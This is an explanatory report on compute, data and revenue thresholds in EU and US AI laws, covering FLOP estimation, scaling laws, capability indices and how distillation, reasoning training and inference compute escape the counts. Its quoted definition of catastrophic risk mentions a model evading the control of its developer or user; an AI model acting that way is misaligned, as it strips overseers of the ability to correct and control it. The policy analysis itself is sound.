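# Compute, data and cost thresholds as measures of AI risk, and their effects on competition

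## Thresholds on compute, data and money, and the laws that use them

A resource threshold is a legal cutoff based on the amount of computing power, data, spending or revenue associated with an AI model or its developer. Most safety duties apply only to models or developers above the cutoff. Since 2023, governments in the European Union and the United States have used such thresholds to identify the general-purpose models (large models that can write, code and answer questions on almost any subject) that they think need extra scrutiny. They usually start with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

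These laws aim to prevent rare but very large harms. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would set national rules, defines "catastrophic risk" in a typical way, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone build or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

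Nobody can directly measure the risk from an AI model before it materialises. A regulator could test models for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could materially help cause mass harm, but only once the models exist, and someone must first decide which of them are worth the expense. Lawmakers have therefore turned to a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that this is ordinary regulatory practice. They give the example of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess systemic risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the Union. The number of users is a reasonable guide to which platforms to examine, though having many users is not itself a harm.

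### Counting training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, which people often confuse with a chip's speed in operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Developers reach that total in months by running thousands of chips at once.

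There are two standard ways to estimate the total, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out both. One works from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, by their peak speed, and by the share of that peak they actually achieved. The other works from the design of the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens (the word fragments it learns from). The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. The computer first does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process the token. It then works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations,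 or four per parameter.

Two older models, whose developers published the necessary figures, show how the formula behaves. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta gives the same figure, which can be checked with the hardware method. Meta reported using 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, whose peak speed is 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips ran at 40% of that peak, in line with the utilisation Meta reported, they performed about 4.4 × 10^25 operations. That is about 16% more than Meta's figure, within the 30% error the Commission accepts.

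DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, needs more care. It has 671 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network. About 37 billion parameters are active for any one token, and only those cost compute. With 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The Commission offers its formula for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, so P is the total number of parameters. Putting DeepSeek's total of 671 billion into the formula would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times the correct figure, and would wrongly place the model above the EU's main threshold.

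Calculated correctly, the two models' training compute puts them in different legal positions. DeepSeek-V3 used far more than 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose, but only a third of the 10^25 FLOP that would bring the EU's heavier duties. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times 10^25 FLOP. Neither model reached 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in every American law discussed below.

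These laws mostly account for training data through their compute thresholds. The Commission argues that one compute threshold can replace separate thresholds for model size and training data, because compute rises with the product of the two. Money is an additional test, applied to the developer. The state laws reserve their heavier duties for companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would combine revenue with spending on AI.

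### The lines in law

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Compute line | Main duties above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP (indicative) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training data | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable) | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Same dates |
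| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; large developers also publish safety protocols | Amended version signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Similar to California and New York, plus audits of large developers | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
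| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 operations | Transparency and incident reports; larger developers also publish a framework and undergo yearly audits | Introduced 23 July 2026; not law |

The two European thresholds have different legal weight. The 10^23 figure is only indicative and comes from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind the courts. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech, which is not general-purpose because it can do only one narrow task. The 10^25 figure is in the Act itself. Models above it are presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore to pose systemic risk.

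A developer can contest that presumption but bears the burden of proof. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, and it may attach benchmark results or forecasts to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept safeguards as an argument for exemption, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials can also designate a model that used less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

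Open-source developers who release a model under a genuinely free licence and publish its parameters are exempt from several of the documentation duties, but only if the model is below the same threshold.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply. The 10^25 threshold has not changed, although experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

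The American laws define frontier models by training compute. The text of SB 53, reproduced by the California Department of Technology, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. How dangerous a particular model is does not affect whether it meets the definition. New York and Illinois follow California closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the New York law does not cover companies that only use or build on other developers' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country.

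In California, large developers must publish the framework they use to manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). These duties require disclosure, but a developer doesn't need a permit to train or release a model above the 10^26 threshold.

The FRONTIER Act would keep the same numerical threshold but replace much of the state regulation. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it with five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a Democratic cosponsor, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties of their own on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The summary names the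 California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The bill's prospects are poor for now. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses.

### Where 10^26 came from

The threshold in all four American texts comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the federal government about any model they were training with more than 10^26 operations, to describe how they protected its parameters from theft, and to share the results of safety tests. A lower threshold applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but by then state legislators were already using the figure in their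 own bills.

No model had reached 10^26 when the order appeared, which Heim and Koessler regard as deliberate. They distinguish thresholds set below, level with and above the most advanced models of the day, and they put the EU's in the second group and the executive order's in the third. A threshold above every existing model makes sense, they argue, if the regulator believes that no current model is dangerous enough to regulate but the next generation might be. On that reasoning, the order's threshold reflected a judgement that the models of 2023 did not yet need regulating.

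Such a judgement goes out of date quickly. Heim and Koessler report that the compute behind leading models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, it grows tenfold, the gap between the EU and American thresholds, in about 20 months. The first model to pass 10^26 was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in February 2025, sixteen months after the order. By the time the states wrote the same number into law, the largest developers were already passing it.

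The Center for Data Innovation, the think tank that supplies the Grok 3 date, argues in an August 2026 commentary, *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, that the figure has no strong technical basis. Heim and Koessler would not dispute much of this, since they write that the risk from any given amount of compute is highly uncertain. Their defence of thresholds does not depend on the exact number.

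The same commentary notes that New York's law originally covered only models whose training compute had cost at least $100 million. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one and gains much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. The amendments of March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording. This made it easier to comply with both laws and left New York with a threshold based more purely on compute.

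### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds but concede that training compute is connected to risk only through three loose relationships. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its training data or similar data. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk. But some abilities seem to emerge suddenly, and how much risk an ability creates depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

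Compute is connected to risk through a chain of three imperfect correlations, and each one weakens the connection. If, for illustration, each link had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors at each step were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

They still favour compute for the start of a regulatory process because it is a single number that a developer can easily calculate from its own plans before the model exists. Large training runs cost so much that companies budget for them in advance, so they know roughly how much compute a model will take. The Commission therefore requires developers to estimate compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it at that point if the estimate exceeds 10^25. A model's capabilities can't be tested that early, and its users can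 be counted only later still.

Outsiders can also check the figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the customer's data or model design. The check is weaker when a developer owns its data centres, as several of the largest developers do.

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer could train a model to do badly on one benchmark and lose little, whereas cutting the compute would make the model less capable overall. This holds if the training method stays the same, but better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Heim and Koessler treat this as gradual progress, separate from evasion. Distillation fits that description less well, since a developer with access to a stronger model can use it deliberately.

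Finally, Heim and Koessler argue that a high compute threshold spares small developers, because compute costs money. They estimate that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. These figures assume a chip rental price that they admit is optimistic, and exclude staff and experiments. Start-ups and university groups seldom spend that much on a single run. But this protection weakens over time if the threshold stays fixed. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost $7 million after seven years.

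They conclude that the cruder the proxy, the lighter and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator and examine the model closely. Whether it must then adopt expensive safeguards should depend on what the examination finds. Temporary precautions are acceptable if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary.

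The state laws largely follow this rule because they mostly require disclosure. The EU Act goes further and requires developers above the threshold to reduce risks, though Heim and Koessler think regulators can adjust that duty according to test results. The FRONTIER Act would use both stages. Compute would determine which developers must report, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, except that a preliminary determination would allow a provisional order of up to 45 days.

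### How a threshold can fail, and how to judge one

A threshold based on a proxy can miss a hazardous model that falls below it, leaving the developer with none of the duties, or needlessly cover a model that poses no serious hazard, making its developer do unnecessary work. Raising the threshold reduces needless coverage but misses more hazardous models, and lowering it does the reverse. Only a measure that follows hazard more closely can reduce both errors.

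The balance between missing models that the law should cover and covering others needlessly depends on how much harm each error does. Missing a model could allow the catastrophe that the law exists to prevent. Covering one needlessly imposes what the Center for Data Innovation calls a "compliance tax", which may be a few reports or a full programme of audits. Light duties therefore justify a lower threshold than heavy ones do. Training compute alone is not enough to determine which error has occurred. DeepSeek-V3 falls below 10^25 FLOP, but whether the law should have covered it depends on its capabilities.

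The first test of any threshold is whether the models above it are more dangerous than those below it, and whether that remains true as training methods improve.

Even a perfect measure of hazard would be of little use as a threshold if nobody could calculate it until after the model was released. Under California's statute, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, and it must favour ones that are simple, that developers can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three criteria, while measures that track hazard more closely tend to do worse.

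The remaining test of a threshold is how it affects competition and developers' incentives to spend on safety. Some compliance costs are the same regardless of a firm's size, so a threshold that covers small firms can help large ones. One that exempts small firms makes it easier for them to compete, but also gives them a reason to stay below it. A newcomer planning a training run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations could avoid California's law altogether by cutting the run by a tenth, and would lose very little capability.

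## Comparisons between models: how well training compute predicts capability

Compute thresholds rest on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more capable. This holds quite predictably among models that one developer builds in the same way. The relation is much weaker across developers and years, and since late 2024 several of the largest gains in capability have added little to the compute total used in the laws.

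### Scaling laws and the capability index

Researchers describe the effect of compute with scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from the resources that went into training it. A simple version is:

L = E + a × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute and E is the loss that would remain no matter how much compute the developer used. Researchers find the constants a and α by training a series of models of increasing size. α is small. If it were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove 11% of the loss above E, and the next tenfold increase would remove 11% of what was left.

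A scaling law holds for one combination of architecture, kind of data and training method. A developer can use it to forecast a large run from small ones, but a better combination shifts the whole curve. The law also predicts loss, which is not a direct measure of useful abilities. Comparing abilities across many models is hard because different models are given different tests, and the best models soon score near 100% on any given test.

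Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way around this. Working at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, they collected 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted one formula to all of them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (A − H)))

A is the model's capability, H is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the sets of benchmarks used to test the models overlap, the fit can place all the models on a single scale, much as an examiner can compare students who took different exams that share some questions.

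The formula has no term for compute. When Ho and colleagues then plotted capability against training compute, they found that it rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm:

A = k × ln(C) + b

The slope k is how much capability increases with compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta used one recipe for all sizes within a generation. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and its successor GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap of 0.56. The slope is uncertain, because it was 0.20 for Llama 2 but 0.12 for Llama 3.1, and they could not explain the difference.

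Epoch AI maintains an updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. On the ECI, the Llama slope corresponds to a gain of about 9 points for ten times the compute, or between 7 and 11 depending on the generation. In November 2026 Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model, which gives better-founded uncertainty ranges. The index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* confirms that the new version still assumes nothing about how capability relates to compute, so any relation between them comes from the data. The scores below date from September 2026, before the change.

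Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary models, and by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 9 points, that growth would add only about 6 points a year. The 9-point figure comes from older models and may not apply exactly to newer ones, but by this estimate more than half of the recent progress at the frontier has come from something other than larger training runs.

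### How far models with equal compute differ

The widest comparison across developers, *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It estimates how much of the variation in their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, came from compute, release period, developer, and factors specific to each model. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%. But compute explained only 32% of the variation among all the models, and 45% among those from the ten major developers.

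Even after allowing for compute, release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into test results 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th. By the same estimates, two such models with equal compute might score 65% and 35%. The EU and American thresholds differ by only a factor of ten, so differences in efficiency can outweigh the gap between them.

Mertens and colleagues give compute a larger role at the frontier, where they attribute 80–90% of performance to it. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 32%, because it is a share of a single leading model's fitted score, while the 32% is a share of the differences between many models. It still supports the idea that a developer needed a very large training run to take the lead. However, the leading model at the end of their sample was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and within months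 OpenAI produced a better model using less compute.

The best score achieved with a given amount of training compute also rises over time. Ho and colleagues grouped models with nearly equal training compute and tracked the best score in each group. It typically rose by about 0.4 units a year, roughly the gain expected from ten times the compute. They consider this direct comparison less reliable than their main estimates because each group held only a few models.

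Even among models released at about the same time, the one trained with more compute is not always more capable. GPT-5 was released a month after xAI's Grok 4 and, according to Ho and colleagues, used about a fifth as much training compute, but it scored 150 on the ECI against Grok 4's 147. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which implies about 10^26 for GPT-5. The most capable model of August 2025 was therefore very close to the American threshold, but the estimates are too rough to tell whether it was above or below.

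### Large gains from little counted compute

Llama 3.1 405B used about eleven times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V3. If both had been trained the same way, Llama would have been expected to score about 10 points higher on the ECI, but it scored 129 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 133. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two may be about equal, and DeepSeek had five more months to learn from other developers. Still, the EU threshold places its heavier duties on Llama, which was probably the weaker model.

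Reasoning training appears to have produced larger differences in capability between models with similar training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first versions of o1, its first reasoning model, which it probably built on GPT-4o. *Three challenges facing compute-based AI policies*, a 2025 essay that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind, compares GPT-4o with o1 at its high-effort setting. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, they scored 50% and 95%. The essay estimates that the extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, and part of the gain came from letting o1 reason at greater length before answering.

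DeepSeek disclosed more about its reasoning models. For R1-Zero, in January 2025, it took the pre-trained version of DeepSeek-V3 and applied 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. The model's score on the AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for US high-school students, rose from 10% to 71%. The essay estimates that this used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Adding it to DeepSeek-V3's total gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU threshold.

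OpenAI then used the approach for GPT-5, which replaced the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the ECI but took less training compute, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training (everything after pre-training) with a smaller base model. The same page lists Epoch AI's September 2025 forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-5. On that view, the fall in compute was temporary, because developers had found a way to improve models with less compute and would use it at small scale before scaling it up.

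DeepSeek published two newer comparisons in 2026. Its technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at the end of pre-training, V4-Flash beat the older V3.2 on most benchmarks with about a third of the compute per token. V4-Flash activates 13 billion parameters for each token, and V3.2 activates 37 billion. DeepSeek credits better architecture, data and training methods. In September, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reported that a model activating at most 16 billion parameters matched V4-Pro, which activates 49 billion. DeepSeek made both comparisons itself, and total compute also depends on how many tokens each model was trained on.

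V4-Flash has only 13 billion active parameters, however, so its pre-training would reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP only after about 1,300 trillion tokens, almost ninety times as many as DeepSeek-V3 trained on. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take 128 trillion. Unless DeepSeek used an extraordinary amount of compute for reinforcement learning, the model is far below the American threshold and very probably below the European one. Its July 2026 version scored 154 on the ECI, 4 points above GPT-5, which had led the index a year earlier. The index may overstate its capability somewhat, since Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tune them more aggressively to benchmarks. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek describes V4-Flash as weaker than V4-Pro on some complex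 tasks and on some that demand broad knowledge.

### How capability escapes the count

Reasoning training starts from a pre-trained model. The developer gives it problems whose answers a program can check, has it attempt each one many times, and adjusts its parameters to make the successful lines of reasoning more likely. After many rounds the model learns to plan, test its steps and correct mistakes. The EU and California both count these operations towards a model's training compute, but the total treats every operation alike, although some add far more capability than others. According to the Epoch AI essay, OpenAI would have gained almost nothing from using o1's extra compute for more pre-training. The gap between measured compute and capability may narrow as reasoning training grows, because a developer that does a lot of it will push its total towards the threshold. In 2025 the essay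 reported that spending on reasoning training was increasing about tenfold every three to five months.

In distillation, a large "teacher" model processes the training text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A smaller "student" model learns to reproduce those probabilities, which carry more information than the correct token alone. Compute is needed to train the teacher, run it over the text, and train the student, but regulators typically count only the student's training.

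Suppose a student model with 30 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens. By the standard formula, its own training takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold. The teacher has 500 billion active parameters and only has to process the text, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, or another 10^25 FLOP. Including that work would put the student over the threshold, even without counting the compute used to train the teacher.

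Distillation can greatly reduce training compute. The essay cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. But the student can be too small, at least for reasoning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that training on a teacher's written reasoning reliably helped only students of about 7 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones tended to produce long, wrong chains of argument. A model of that size is still very small by the standards of the thresholds.

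Synthetic data is a looser form of the same transfer, in which the stronger model writes text, exercises or worked solutions and the developer trains the new model on them. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write much of the training material for its small model Phi-4, which the essay estimates took compute equal to about a quarter of the pre-training budget. Models can also filter and rewrite existing data, or build practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes, as the Chinese company Moonshot had them do for Kimi K2. It is hard to say where such preparation ends and training begins. Some developers may also look more efficient than they are because someone else supplied part of the compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and they suggest teacher models and good data among the possible explanations.

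Many problems have no answer that a program can check, so developers train a separate reward model to grade the main model's attempts. Training it may require generating and judging millions of responses. This compute goes into a model whose parameters the developer never releases, but the quality of its grades limits what the main model can learn. OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

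Compute used after training, called inference compute, can improve a model's results without changing its training total. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts and the user can recognise a correct solution, at least one of twenty independent attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 43 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest on the general index of the testing company Artificial Analysis.

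Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation at inference. He gives no measurement to support this. The user would also pay for the extra computation each time, which could deter a company serving millions of customers far more than someone who needs one answer.

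Tools and other software around a model can raise its capability without changing its parameters. Anthropic's Claude Code lets a model read files, run programs and receive the results, and the Epoch AI essay shows that OpenAI's o3 performs markedly better with tools than without. The developer may not control these additions, since other companies can build them after the model is released.

### What the EU and American rules count

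The EU defines training compute more broadly than California does. The preamble to the AI Act includes computation for methods meant to improve a model before deployment, and names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A regulator could argue that this extends to reward models, although the Epoch AI essay treats them as uncounted everywhere. California counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but its statute doesn't mention synthetic data. The essay says Biden's executive order also left out synthetic data. Two developers could therefore do identical work but report different totals, one under the EU's definition and the other under California's.

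Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company can't find out or estimate its training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3.

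The one-third rule sensibly exempts the many companies that adjust a model for customer service or legal drafting. But the reasoning training behind R1-Zero used only a fifth as much compute as training its base model, and for o1 the share was probably less than a tenth. If an outside company had done the same work, the rule would not have made it the provider of a new model, even though this training produced some of the largest jumps in capability on record.

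Since New York dropped its distillation clause in March 2026, its law counts a distilled model as a frontier model only if the compute used to train that model exceeds 10^26 operations. The law still covers a large developer that distils its own frontier model, because the original model still counts. It does not cover another company that trains a model on the original's outputs if that company has no frontier model of its own.

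Ansari points out that neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked American order attaches any duty to inference compute. The state laws also define frontier models by training compute alone. One reason is that developers can add up their training compute before release, but inference compute depends on what each user later does. Lawmakers could count it only by setting a limit per task or assuming a typical level of use.

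### Hooker's objection and the defence of a filter

Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her argument for policymakers. Other fields successfully use numerical thresholds, such as those for low birth weight or the distance between aircraft and obstacles, but those numbers have a direct and well-tested relation to harm. Hooker argues that training compute lacks such a relation for two reasons. Better data, post-training and architecture change how much capability a given amount of compute produces. The harm from a given capability also depends on the training data, safety measures and where people use the model.

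Hooker concludes that a fixed compute threshold will pick out the wrong models as methods change. Cohere adds that developers will have a reason to manage their compute figures instead of the risk. Cohere has an interest in the question because it develops models, but the later development of reasoning models supports much of Hooker's prediction about capability.

Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks because it compares models by size, not compute. For example, Falcon 180B, a 2023 model, did worse than Llama 3 8B despite having about 22 times as many parameters (180 billion against 8 billion). But Llama trained on over four times as many tokens (15 trillion against 3.5 trillion), so by the standard formula Falcon used only about five times as much compute. The example still counts against compute as a measure of capability, but less strongly.

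Defenders reply that a filter need not predict capability precisely. The Epoch AI essay suggests that the filter could identify which models deserve scrutiny, and regulators could then find out what those models can do. This argument is also central to Heim and Koessler's case for compute as a first filter. Some critics accept compute for a limited purpose. In autumn 2024, Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* called it a reasonable approximation for the models that the four largest AI companies would train over the next couple of years, but a poor basis for anything lasting. Ansari considers compute thresholds necessary but not sufficient.

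The reply is sound but limited. A compute threshold can work as a filter even if compute explains only a third of the variation in capability among models, provided that nearly all the models worth examining are above the threshold.

The EU's compute threshold can miss a model that is nearly as capable as the leader. DeepSeek-R1, the finished reasoning model that followed R1-Zero, scored 140 on the ECI in January 2025, when the leader, o1, had 143. That difference equals two to three months of progress at the pace of the reasoning models, yet the training compute of R1's base model was far below the threshold. The Commission could use its power to designate models below the threshold to cover such a model, but officials would first have to notice it by some means other than compute.

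Hooker's objection is much stronger against a law meant to catch every model above a fixed level of danger than against one meant to monitor the most advanced models. The EU Act's standard is relative to the most advanced models of the day. Missing V4-Flash in July 2026 would therefore be no great failure, because GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored about 7 points higher. But if a certain level of capability is dangerous regardless of what other models exist, the standard has to be absolute. V4-Flash had passed the level of the previous summer's best model with a fraction of the compute, and a fixed compute threshold will miss more and more models of that kind as methods improve.

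### Undisclosed compute and general benchmarks

Testing either position has become harder because leading developers now publish little about their training runs. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known run, although the best ECI score had risen from 150 to 166. GPT-6 Astra had the top score, and OpenAI has not disclosed even its parameter count. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods, so the statistical studies rely on older and more open models. The slope that Ho and colleagues use, for example, comes entirely from Meta's Llama models.

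Regulators may receive better figures, but they have to take them largely on trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical means of checking the compute that developers report. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies do not necessarily track the exact amount themselves. Cloud companies' records can help, but Hyperdimensional warns that a developer could spread a run across several data centres so that no single provider sees the total.

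Capability scores also have limits. Developers may tune models to well-known tests, although Ho and colleagues found only a small, statistically insignificant advantage on the benchmarks that laboratories like to report. A high score also does not guarantee that a model can do real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organisation gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index.

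More important for safety law, a general score can hide the particular skills that make a model hazardous. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the general index and its mathematics version, but Claude Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering. Epoch AI calculates a separate index for cyber skills, using many tests that are not in the general one. It cautions that a highly specialised model can have a low general score and still be very capable in its own field. Executive Order 14110 made some allowance for this by setting a lower threshold for biological models, 10^23 operations, but the three state laws have no equivalent.

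## Measurements of how fast a given capability gets cheaper to train

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less training compute, so a threshold fixed in FLOP comes to correspond to a higher level of capability than lawmakers had in mind. Researchers' estimates of the yearly efficiency gain, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls in a year, range from less than 2 to about 60.

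### How a threshold ages

On a graph of capability against training compute, each way of building models has its own rising curve. Better algorithms or data move the curve to the left, because a developer can reach the same height with less compute. If the curve moves by the same factor g every year, then:

compute needed after t years = original compute ÷ g^t

Executive Order 14110 set its threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023. Three years later, the compute needed to match what a run of that size would have produced in 2023 depends heavily on g:

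At 2.2 times a year: 10^26 ÷ 2.2^3 ≈ 9 × 10^24 FLOP

At 3 times a year: 10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

At 10 times a year: 10^26 ÷ 10^3 = 10^23 FLOP

All three results are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The middle one is close to the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. The last equals the level at which the European Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

Nobody had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP in 2023, so the example compares today's models with a hypothetical one. The formula also assumes that improvements help small and large training runs equally, which some of the evidence below contradicts.

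### Estimates from past models

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 that had known sizes, training data and scores on standard tests of text prediction. They then fitted a scaling law in which parameters and data become more productive over time:

L = E + A ÷ (P × e^(a × t))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(b × t))^β

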